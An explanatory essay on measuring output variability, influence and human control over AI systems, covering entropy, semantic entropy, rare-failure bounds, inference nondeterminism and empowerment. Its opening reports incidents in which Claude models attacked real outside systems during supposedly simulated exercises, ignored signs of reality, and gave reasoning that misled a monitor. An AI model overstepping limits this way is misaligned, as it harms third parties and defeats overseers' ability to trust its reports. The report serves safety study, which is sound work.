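In four serious incidents, Anthropic's Claude models unexpectedly broke into real outside systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

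The testers were therefore wrong about the environment before any model acted. They were also wrong about the models, which tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and pressed on recklessly with the task. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours, but its pre-release checks didn't show that they could become this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In Baum and colleagues' terms, people could foresee the type of harm but not this instance of it.

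Even a person who watched one of the runs would have learned little about the others. One model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it kept attacking in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The models' written reasoning was misleading too. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, a claim that appeared repeatedly in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought that this reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that it had relied on the reasoning too heavily. Later tests showed that an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

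Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen did better, catching this kind of behaviour reliably in tests. Fresh copies of the model behind the worst incident were also much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual results without the earlier context. The experiment didn't involve human reviewers, but they may also benefit from seeing results this way, since someone who has followed an agent's reasoning for hours may have accepted its premises.

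Finding the incidents took months. The first search covered about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January, which staff came across in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious. At one minute per record, a person would have needed about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million. The people in charge had to trust one AI system to find misbehaviour by others, so they need some idea of what it misses.

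Anthropic has since recreated parts of the worst incident in a simulation. The model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These rates are hard to turn into a forecast because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

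## Measuring how much outputs vary for one prompt

Anthropic estimated how often its models would repeat the worst incident by running the same situation many times and counting the results. Anyone who can run a model can use the same method to measure a prompt's output spread, meaning how much the outputs differ from run to run.

Suppose a company wants to know what its support agent will write when a customer asks for $200 back for a broken coffee machine. The procedure has five steps:

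1. Fix the prompt and everything that goes with it, including the hidden instructions, the retrieved documents, the model version and the settings.
2. Run it many times, say 100, and start afresh each time so that no run has an earlier letter in its input.
3. Choose a level of description, such as exact wording or the decision on the refund.
4. Put letters that are the same at that level into one group.
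5. Compute the spread from the sizes of the groups.

It is best to decide how wide the groups should be before reading the letters, because almost any set of letters looks consistent if the groups are wide enough.

In this example, no two of the 100 letters have the same wording, but 90 grant the full refund, 8 offer half and 2 refuse.

### Three measures of spread

The exact-match rate is the share of output pairs that are identical. A hundred letters form 4,950 pairs. No two letters have the same wording, so the exact-match rate is zero, but in 4,034 pairs (81 percent) both letters give the same decision.

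Average pairwise distance also takes account of how different two outputs are. With n outputs and a distance d between any two of them, it is

D = Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)/2), taken over all pairs

If the distance is the difference in the amount refunded, two letters picked at random differ by about $22 on average.

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the output Y remains once the prompt x is known:

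H(Y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of output y for prompt x, which the company estimates from the share of letters in each group. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A hundred equally likely wordings have an entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The three decisions have an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.08 × 3.644 + 0.02 × 5.644, or 0.54 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy, which is 100 for the wording and about 1.5 for the decision.

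| Level of description | Size of groups | Exact-match rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 100 groups of 1 | 0% | 6.64 bits |
| Decision on the refund | 90, 8 and 2 | 81% | 0.54 bits |
| Whether the letter admits fault | 97 and 3 | 94% | 0.19 bits |

The last row is for the company's lawyer, who may not mind about $200 but would be very concerned if three letters said that the machine was dangerous. All three rows describe the same letters, so calling an agent's outputs "highly variable" means little without specifying the level of description.

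The 6.64 bits of uncertainty in the wording are the sum of 0.54 bits about the decision and 6.10 bits about how the letter expresses it. About 92 percent of the measured uncertainty therefore has no effect on how much money the customer gets.

Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are. If the eight partial offers had been for $199 instead of $100, the entropy of the decision would still be 0.54 bits, but the average distance would drop from $22 to $8. Distance is usually the more useful measure for sums of money, doses or delays. Entropy suits outcomes that have no meaningful distance between them, such as which of several suppliers an agent picks.

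### Grouping answers by meaning

A clerk can sort refund letters by decision quite easily, but answers to open questions are harder to sort, because "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are the same answer to one question and may not be to another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) automated the sorting in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly named a mutation called KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D.

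Their method starts by drawing ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1. A program then takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first answer in every existing group. It puts two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and starts a new group if none fits. Another language model judges the entailment. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and computes the entropy of the groups:

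SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the program can use the share of answers in each group instead, which worked about as well. If six of ten answers named G12C and four named G12D, this simpler version would give a semantic entropy of 0.97 bits, regardless of how the model phrased the answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 percent of the time. For entropy based on exact wording, the figure was 69 percent.

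The grouping can still go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. Separating them is a mistake for a quiz but might not be for a contract. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups answers to medical questions, accepts that several groupings can be valid for the same answers. Its instructions allow answers to be grouped by drug or by class of drug, and those two rules can give different entropies.

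Later methods try to make the grouping less abrupt or easier to check. Kernel language entropy replaces the groups with a network in which the strength of each link depends on how many directions of entailment hold (*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). The two BSkyB answers would get a link of strength 1 instead of 2, so they would count as partly the same. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, map each answer to a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then group nearby points. Their results are roughly as good as with the entailment test, and a reviewer can look at the groups. Semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computing as a single answer, so other researchers have tried to reduce this with semantic entropy probes, which estimate it from the model's internal state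 during one run (*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, 2026).

These measures can't detect an error that a model makes every time. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions from models trained to follow human preferences. On 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning, so their semantic entropy was zero whether they were right or wrong. Preference training seems to be a large part of the reason. In Qwen3-14B, all ten answers agreed on 28.5 percent of questions after such training and on 1 percent before it, though two other model families showed much smaller effects. The 40 percent figure also depends on how Liu grouped the answers, and another method, based on similarity of meaning, gave 79 percent. Low spread makes a model easier to predict, but a supervisor who takes it as a sign of accuracy will miss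 the errors that the model repeats every time.

### Why small samples look too consistent

Drawing only ten letters would save the company money, but it would tend to underestimate the entropy. Suppose the true probabilities are 90 percent for a full refund, 2 percent for a refusal and 8 percent for the third decision. A sample of ten then has an 82 percent chance of containing no refusals. It has a 35 percent chance of containing only full refunds, which would make the estimated entropy zero. The average estimate across all possible samples of ten is about 0.41 bits, while the true entropy is 0.54 bits.

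The error goes in this direction because a sample can omit outcomes that exist but can't include any that don't. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the usual ten-answer estimate of semantic entropy is too low on average. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If ten answers contain k different meanings and f of them occur once, a simple estimate of the total number of meanings is

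10k / (10 − f)

If a sample of answers contains four different meanings, and two of them occur only once, this suggests that there are five meanings in all. McCabe and colleagues combined this kind of estimate with a second one and used the result to adjust the entropy. They tested five models on four sets of questions, and in all 20 combinations the adjusted entropy was closer than the usual figure to an estimate from 100 answers.

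The correction doesn't work for the entropy of the exact wording, because the formula divides by zero when every letter is unique. The 6.64 bits is the most that 100 letters can give, and 1,000 unique letters would have given 9.97 bits. A more recent correction by McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, does better when there are more kinds of outcome than samples, but they note that no method is unbiased in every case. A report of output spread should therefore state the number of runs as well as the level of description.

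### Dividing the variation among its sources

So far the prompt and model have stayed the same, and only the random draw of tokens has changed. In real use, the result can also change because customers phrase the same request differently, the agent's input includes their previous complaints, or the provider replaces the model.

The law of total variance separates them. Let Y be 1 if the agent grants the full refund and 0 otherwise, and let W be the wording of the request. Then

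Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|W)] + Var(E[Y|W])

The first term is the average variance among runs of the same wording. The second is the variance of the average result from one wording to another. The same step can split off further sources. Suppose that half of the customers are polite and half are curt, that the company uses an old and a new version of the model equally often, and that the chances of a full refund are:

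| | Polite request | Curt request |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 70% |
| New model | 70% | 50% |

The overall chance is 70 percent, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Of this, 0.19 comes from sampling and 0.01 each from the wording and the model version.

The wording of a request matters here even though sampling accounts for 90 percent of the variance. Customers who write curtly are 20 percentage points less likely to get their money back, and this difference remains over thousands of letters, while the sampling noise averages out. The shares of variance also depend on what the company chose to vary. If it had tested only polite requests, the wording would have contributed nothing.

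Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, carried out such a division on a large scale. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. They then scored how original the ideas were and counted them:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
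|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Particular pairings of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of one prompt on one model | 11% | 34% |

The choice of prompt strongly affected how original the ideas were but barely affected how many there were, which is unsurprising because none of the prompts aimed to change the number. Some of the ten prompts gave different instructions, such as to adopt a creative persona, so their effect is partly the kind a user wants, unlike the effect of a typing error.

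Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered standard test questions in ways that shouldn't matter. They added typing errors, stray spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant context, or had a model rephrase the questions. They then split the variance in whether answers were correct into differences in difficulty between questions and variation within each question. Variation within questions made up about half of the total for most of the freely downloadable models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Changes to individual words, such as typing errors, lowered the accuracy of both commercial models the most. The worst such change lowered it by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Added context, such as an emotional phrase, lowered it by up to 1.6 and 4.8 points, respectively.

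Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of a typing error from ordinary sampling noise. They therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on the effect of the changes. A tester has to run each version several times to separate the two.

Different sources of variation need different remedies. Averaging many runs reduces sampling noise but not the differences between questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Fixing the seed also removes sampling noise, but only on exactly the same model, so the outputs change with the next update. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of choices that stay the same throughout a test, such as the model or the temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends repeating the test with other choices or reporting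 how sensitive the result is to them.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

A model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should leave no sampling variance. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and collecting 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

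All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. Based on the counts, the entropy is between 3.7 and 6.3 bits for the wording of the whole text, 0.07 bits for the choice at the 103rd token, and zero for the city where he was born.

The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and it does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

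Thinking Machines Lab found that outputs for one prompt can vary because the server processes it alongside different sets of requests. A server handles several users' prompts together in a batch, and it splits up the additions in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Splitting the additions differently changes the token scores very slightly, which can tip a near tie between tokens, and the texts diverge from there. Many engineers had blamed the processors, whose thousands of parallel parts may finish in a different order each time. This isn't the main cause, since the calculations inside a language model give identical results when the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

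To remove the difference, the company rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition for each request no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The new software was slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software and 42 seconds after some improvement.

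The slowdown from making outputs deterministic has since fallen considerably. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep most of the fast methods and fix only the few values through which the batch affects which method is used. On the two models they tested, their software took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. When they changed only the load on a standard server, the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5 percent).

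Such differences can also arise without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies requests sent one at a time and examines the effect of reusing earlier calculations for the opening part of a prompt, which also changes how the server groups the additions. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the processors can matter as well, especially for models that reason at length, because an early difference can grow over a longer output. A company that wants identical outputs next year therefore has to keep the same hardware and software as well as the same model.

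Repeatable outputs help an investigator reconstruct why an agent refused a refund but, like a fixed seed, they don't help anyone predict the answer to a new request. If the agent were fully deterministic, the sampling variance would vanish and each percentage in the refund table would be either 0 or 100 for any exact wording. A customer whose wording led to a refusal would get the same refusal every time they resent the message, while a neighbour who worded the request slightly differently got $200.

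### Failures too rare to show up in the spread

Measures of average spread weight each outcome by its probability, so a rare disaster barely changes them, however bad it is. Suppose one letter in 100,000 includes another customer's bank details. If we group the agent's letters by whether they leak such details, the entropy rises from zero to only about 0.0002 bits, and the exact-match rate stays above 99.99 percent.

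For rare failures the company needs a limit on their probability instead. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An agent that fails once in 100 letters would still get through 300 runs without a failure about 5 percent of the time. If the agent writes 10,000 letters a day, a 1 percent failure rate means about 100 failures a day.

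Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Their advice was for surgeons who read that an operation had a complication rate of zero, or who had not yet had a disaster themselves.

To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean runs. The runs take little effort, but checking them may take a lot. At a minute per letter, a person would need 5,000 hours. A program can check them faster, but if it detects only 80 percent of failures, 300 runs with no alarms provide only as much evidence as 240 fully checked runs, and the limit rises from 1 to 1.25 percent.

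Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rarer failures with fewer runs. *Importance sampling*, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies to language models, uses an altered copy of the model that produces harmful outputs more often. The researchers then scale down each harmful output y by how much less likely the real model was to produce it:

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ P_real(y) / P_altered(y), summed over the harmful outputs

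If 50 of 1,000 letters from the altered copy leak bank details, and each of those letters is 1,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the real model, the real model's estimated leak rate is 0.05 / 1,000, or one in 20,000 letters. At that rate, 1,000 runs of the real model would produce no leaks about 95 percent of the time. But the altered copy may fail in different ways from the original, and if it almost never produces one kind of leak, the estimate will probably be too low.

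*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, without an altered copy. The method pauses at intervals and devotes more of the remaining runs to unfinished texts that seem to be heading towards the failure. It identifies these texts using signals from inside the model, so an outside customer of a closed model generally couldn't use it. Both methods also require someone to define the failure in advance, so they can estimate how often an agent leaks bank details but won't reveal a failure nobody specified, such as the agent starting to promise customers free replacements.

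### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three assumes independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. Three hundred runs of one prompt meet this assumption fairly well, but they provide very little evidence about other prompts.

Suppose the tester runs ten different requests 30 times each without a failure. Even if all ten are completely safe, the same reasoning applied to requests instead of runs allows up to 26 percent of all requests to be unsafe (since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). The company would learn much more about its customers' requests as a whole by using those 300 runs on 300 different requests, though it would learn less about any one request.

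The test requests also have to resemble those customers will send, because more runs of unrepresentative requests only make a wrong figure look more precise. Suppose 2 percent of customers attach a photograph of their receipt, and the agent leaks someone's details in a tenth of those cases but never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.2 percent, or 20 leaks a day in 10,000 letters. If the tester never attaches a photograph, 300,000 clean runs will seem to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, when it is actually 200 times that limit.

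A random sample of 300 real requests would contain about six photographs. More than half of such samples would show no leak, but the limit of 1 percent would at least be true. If the company suspects photographs, it can test 300 requests that include one. If one in ten of those requests caused a leak, the company would almost certainly find the problem within the first 50.

That works only for differences that someone thinks of. For example, Anthropic's earlier tests, however many it ran, could not have limited the risk in a kind of security exercise it had never tried. Some users also look for failures on purpose. A person who finds a sentence that makes the agent pay refunds it shouldn't will send it again and tell others, so the share of dangerous requests grows after the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts, deliberate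 or not, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

Even a well-chosen sample goes out of date. Customers send different requests after Christmas than in July, and a new model version may fail on requests the old one handled safely. The company can keep drawing random samples from the letters its agent sends, and restart its count of clean letters whenever the provider changes the model. If it checks 300 letters a week and the provider updates the model every month, it can check at most about 1,300 letters from each version. Even if all of them are clean, the company can't show by this method alone that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 430.

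## Measuring influence and foresight

Output spread describes how much a system's outputs differ when its instructions stay the same. An AI support agent that refuses every refund has an output spread of zero, and its manager can predict all its decisions. But if the manager has told it to approve refunds, the manager doesn't control it. To find out whether a person controls the output, an examiner also has to change the instructions and see whether the output changes with them.

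Information theory has a measure for this called mutual information, which we can think of as the person's influence:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X is what the person asks for and Y is the output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output for someone who doesn't know the request. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it, averaged over the requests. Influence is therefore how much learning the request reduces uncertainty about the output.

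### Four drinks machines

Imagine four drinks machines, each with buttons for tea, coffee, soup and hot chocolate. Customers press each button equally often.

The tea-only machine pours tea whichever button the customer presses, so the spread and the influence are both zero.

The random machine ignores the buttons and picks one of the four drinks at random. Its spread is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing which button the customer pressed doesn't help predict the drink, so the influence is zero.

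The ordinary machine pours the requested drink 85 percent of the time and each of the other three 5 percent of the time. Its spread is

0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) + 3 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits

(The match with 85 percent is a coincidence.) All four drinks are equally common overall, so H(Y) is 2 bits and the influence is 2 − 0.85, or 1.15 bits.

The miswired machine pours coffee when the tea button is pressed, soup for coffee, chocolate for soup and tea for chocolate. Each button always gives the same drink, so the spread is zero and the influence is 2 bits, the maximum for four buttons. But customers who trust the labels never get the drink they asked for.

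The tea-only and miswired machines have the same spread, but customers have no influence over the tea-only machine and as much as possible over the miswired one. Low spread is therefore no evidence of control. The miswired machine shows that influence isn't enough either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this. Changing which goal leads to which result leaves the mutual information the same, but can reduce a person's chance of success to zero. In the paper's example, two interfaces both score 0.9 bits, but people reach their goal 90 percent of the time with one and never with the other.

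Conversely, evidence that people get what they ask for is evidence that they have influence. If a machine with four equally popular buttons pours the requested drink 85 percent of the time, its customers' influence is at least 1.15 bits, no matter which wrong drinks it pours the rest of the time.

### Scoring the user's forecasts

To distinguish the miswired machine from one that customers control, we need to measure how well customers can predict which drink will come out. Before each press, the customer gives a probability to every drink. The logarithmic score for that press is −log₂ q, where q is the probability they gave to the drink that arrives. The examiner averages the scores, and a lower average means better predictions. A customer who can only guess evenly among four drinks gives each one 25 percent and scores 2 bits.

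| Machine | Output spread | Influence | Customer's forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea-only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Ordinary | 0.85 bits | 1.15 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Miswired | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The last column is for a customer who knows how the first three machines behave but can only guess at the miswired one, giving each possible result equal probability. The ordinary machine is the only one that this customer can both influence and forecast better than by guessing.

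The logarithmic score uses the same units as the spread, and on average no forecaster can score better than the spread. Any excess comes from what the forecaster doesn't know. On the random machine, the score of 2 bits is all spread, so practice won't improve it. On the miswired machine, the score comes entirely from the customer not knowing the wiring, which three presses of different buttons are enough to work out. The customer can then get soup by pressing the coffee button, and so controls the machine even though the labels are still wrong.

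Overconfidence can make people do worse than guessing. A newcomer to the miswired machine who gives 97 percent to the drink on the label and 1 percent to each of the others scores 6.6 bits. On the ordinary machine, someone who is 99 percent sure of getting the right drink scores about 1.25 bits instead of 0.85. Hong and Roth's volunteers were at risk of this because a model's explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy.

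Learning to control a model with prompts is much harder than learning to use four buttons. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), people saw a picture made by an image model and had five attempts to get the same model to reproduce it. The study used ten models and 554 pictures. Other people judged the results unsatisfactory 60 percent of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

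The experimenters also had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts, the best picture from the model's prompts improved 52 percent as much as the best picture from people's prompts. About half of what looked like skill could therefore have come from trying several prompts and getting lucky with one. The participants had influence, because different prompts gave different pictures, but they often couldn't tell which change would bring them closer to the target. Image editors released since the study may be easier to steer.

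### Who influences a loan decision?

The same measure can distinguish the two loan officers who each agree with a model 99 times in 100, one after reading every file and the other without opening any. If the model recommends approving half of the applications, the mutual information between its recommendation and the officer's decision is 0.92 bits for both officers.

An examiner who only watches can't tell a careful officer from one who never opens the file, because the applicant's file affects both the AI's recommendation and the careful officer's decision. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that measuring the causal effect of X requires intervening in X instead of just observing it. The examiner could invent applications, half of them strong and half weak, and toss a coin to decide which recommendation to attach to each. If the officer never opens the file and always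 follows the recommendation, the recommendation has 1 bit of influence and the file has none. If the careful officer follows the file 95 percent of the time, the file has 0.71 bits of influence, and the recommendation has none as long as the officer's mistakes don't depend on it.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) estimates a person's share of responsibility from their relative contribution to the outputs of a combined human and automated system. The initial version assumes that the system's statistics stay the same, which is a strong assumption when a provider updates its model every few months.

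Small samples make influence look larger than it is, because they make the spread look smaller. If a tester presses each button of the random machine ten times, the estimated influence will average about 0.19 bits, although the true figure is zero. To check for this, the tester can repeatedly shuffle which drink goes with which button and recalculate the influence. If the shuffled results often give a similar figure, the original result could easily be chance.

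Generated texts and pictures are rarely identical, so a tester has to group them or measure how similar they are. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) uses similarities among outputs and among prompts to split the variety in a collection into a part that comes from the prompts and a part that the model adds. The paper compares two sets of pictures of dogs and birds, one with similar prompts but varied breeds, and one with the same dog and bird in the different scenes that the prompts described. An ordinary diversity score was higher for the set with different scenes, while the score for the model's own contribution was higher for the set with different breeds. If a model's probabilities are available, a tester can also use them to approximate the mutual information between prompts and responses, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood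 Vectors* (2026) does.

### The information that control requires

Once a system is running, a person's control over it depends on what they can learn from it as well as on their influence, which concerns what they can send to it. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can add at most one bit to the reduction in the system's uncertainty that the controller could achieve without observing it.

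Suppose a coin has landed out of sight, and you want it to show heads. You can turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, you can't improve on even odds. Looking gives you one bit of information, which lets you remove one bit of uncertainty. If you see the coin through frosted glass and read it correctly 85 percent of the time, you get 0.39 bits. The coin ends up heads 85 percent of the time, so its uncertainty also falls by 0.39 bits.

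A controller is limited both by the number of different responses available to it (Ashby's law of requisite variety) and by the information it uses to choose among them (Touchette and Lloyd's theorem). A reviewer may have the power to change any decision, but if the summary they see reveals very little about which decisions are wrong, they can't correct many of them by choosing more carefully which ones to change.

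The exception is an action that leads to the same result from any starting point. If you can pick up the coin and place it heads up by touch, you don't need to see how it landed. A stop button works like this when stopping is always safe. Touchette and Lloyd also point out that control requires more than limiting uncertainty. If you want heads, someone who reliably turns the coin to tails removes as much uncertainty as someone who turns it to heads, but doesn't achieve what you want.

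### Empowerment

A supervisor who has a working stop button but has never needed it hasn't yet influenced anything. It would be odd to conclude that the supervisor has no control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, developed a measure of potential influence called empowerment, which essentially counts the options that are available and visible to an organism. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

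empowerment = max I(X;Y), taken over all probabilities of choosing each action

Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them another option. If every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach and perceive. A supervisor who can either stop an agent or let it continue therefore has 1 bit of empowerment, even if they never stop it.

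The distinction matters when people make one request much more often than others. Suppose a manager instructs an agent to approve refunds 99 percent of the time and to refuse them 1 percent of the time, and the agent always complies. The manager's influence is only 0.08 bits because the decision is nearly always the same, but their empowerment is 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which depends on its picture of the world. A supervisor whose stop button no longer works may think they have 1 bit of empowerment when they have none. Customers of the miswired drinks machine have 2 bits even before they know the wiring, so empowerment should be reported together with the forecast score.

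### Predictable outputs and the model's habits

A user may be able to predict an output because the model gives nearly everyone the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this sameness in more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which left plenty of room for variety.

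In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a social media page about wealth and self-help. Answers to rephrased requests could still share whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues reported that the metaphors about time formed two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

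Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the effect. The original study's baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. Some of the effect remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often.

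Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones instead of two clusters. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. They point out that nobody has compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus.

That comparison is essential for deciding whether AI is making writing less varied, but it matters less for control. Even if most poets would also have written about a river, the user didn't ask for one. Someone who knows only the topic can predict the river, so an accurate prediction here isn't evidence that the user determined the answer.

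Part of the problem is that a request can leave out what the user wants. If a hundred people want different metaphors but all type the same five words, the differences between their wishes can't affect the answers, however responsive the model is. Similarly, in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' framework, if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the behaviour can reveal at most one bit about the goal. The model's tendencies determine whatever the request leaves open, just as an image generator determined the breed and colour of the cat in the Copyright Office's example.

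Users can weaken these habits by rewording their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor on each of twelve topics. One told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas didn't increase significantly, and more answers couldn't be classified. The wording had some influence, but the experiment didn't test whether a user with a particular metaphor in mind could get it.

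### Choosing one picture out of 2,496

By his own account, Jason Allen had at least 624 grids of four pictures to choose from. Choosing one of 2,496 pictures conveys at most

log₂ 2,496 = log₂ 624 + log₂ 4 = 9.3 + 2 = 11.3 bits

This is as much information as picking one word from a list of 2,496. The figure is a maximum because it assumes that every picture was equally likely to be chosen. If 2,400 of them had such obvious faults that anyone could have predicted their rejection, choosing among the other 96 would convey at most 6.6 bits.

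The figure covers only that one choice, not the prompts, the later edits or any effect that earlier choices had on later pictures. If Allen had picked a picture from every grid and used it as the starting point for the next, his choices could have conveyed up to 1,248 bits.

The calculation does show that the final choice can't account for most of the picture's detail, which takes far more than 11.3 bits to describe. The rest must have come from the prompts, Midjourney or Allen's edits. This supports the US Copyright Office's view that choosing a picture is different from creating its expression, but the calculation doesn't measure how much of that expression came from the prompts.

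A low number of bits doesn't rule out authorship either. A photographer who takes 2,496 pictures and publishes one also conveys at most 11.3 bits by choosing it, but may have authored every picture by choosing the angle, lighting and exposure. The Supreme Court's test in *Feist* requires a little creativity, not a minimum number of bits.

A high number doesn't establish authorship either. Suppose an image generator accepts about 4.3 billion different seeds, and a user types one at random. The seed can convey up to 32 bits, nearly three times as many as Allen's choice. But the user has no idea what picture it will produce, whereas Allen had seen the picture he chose.

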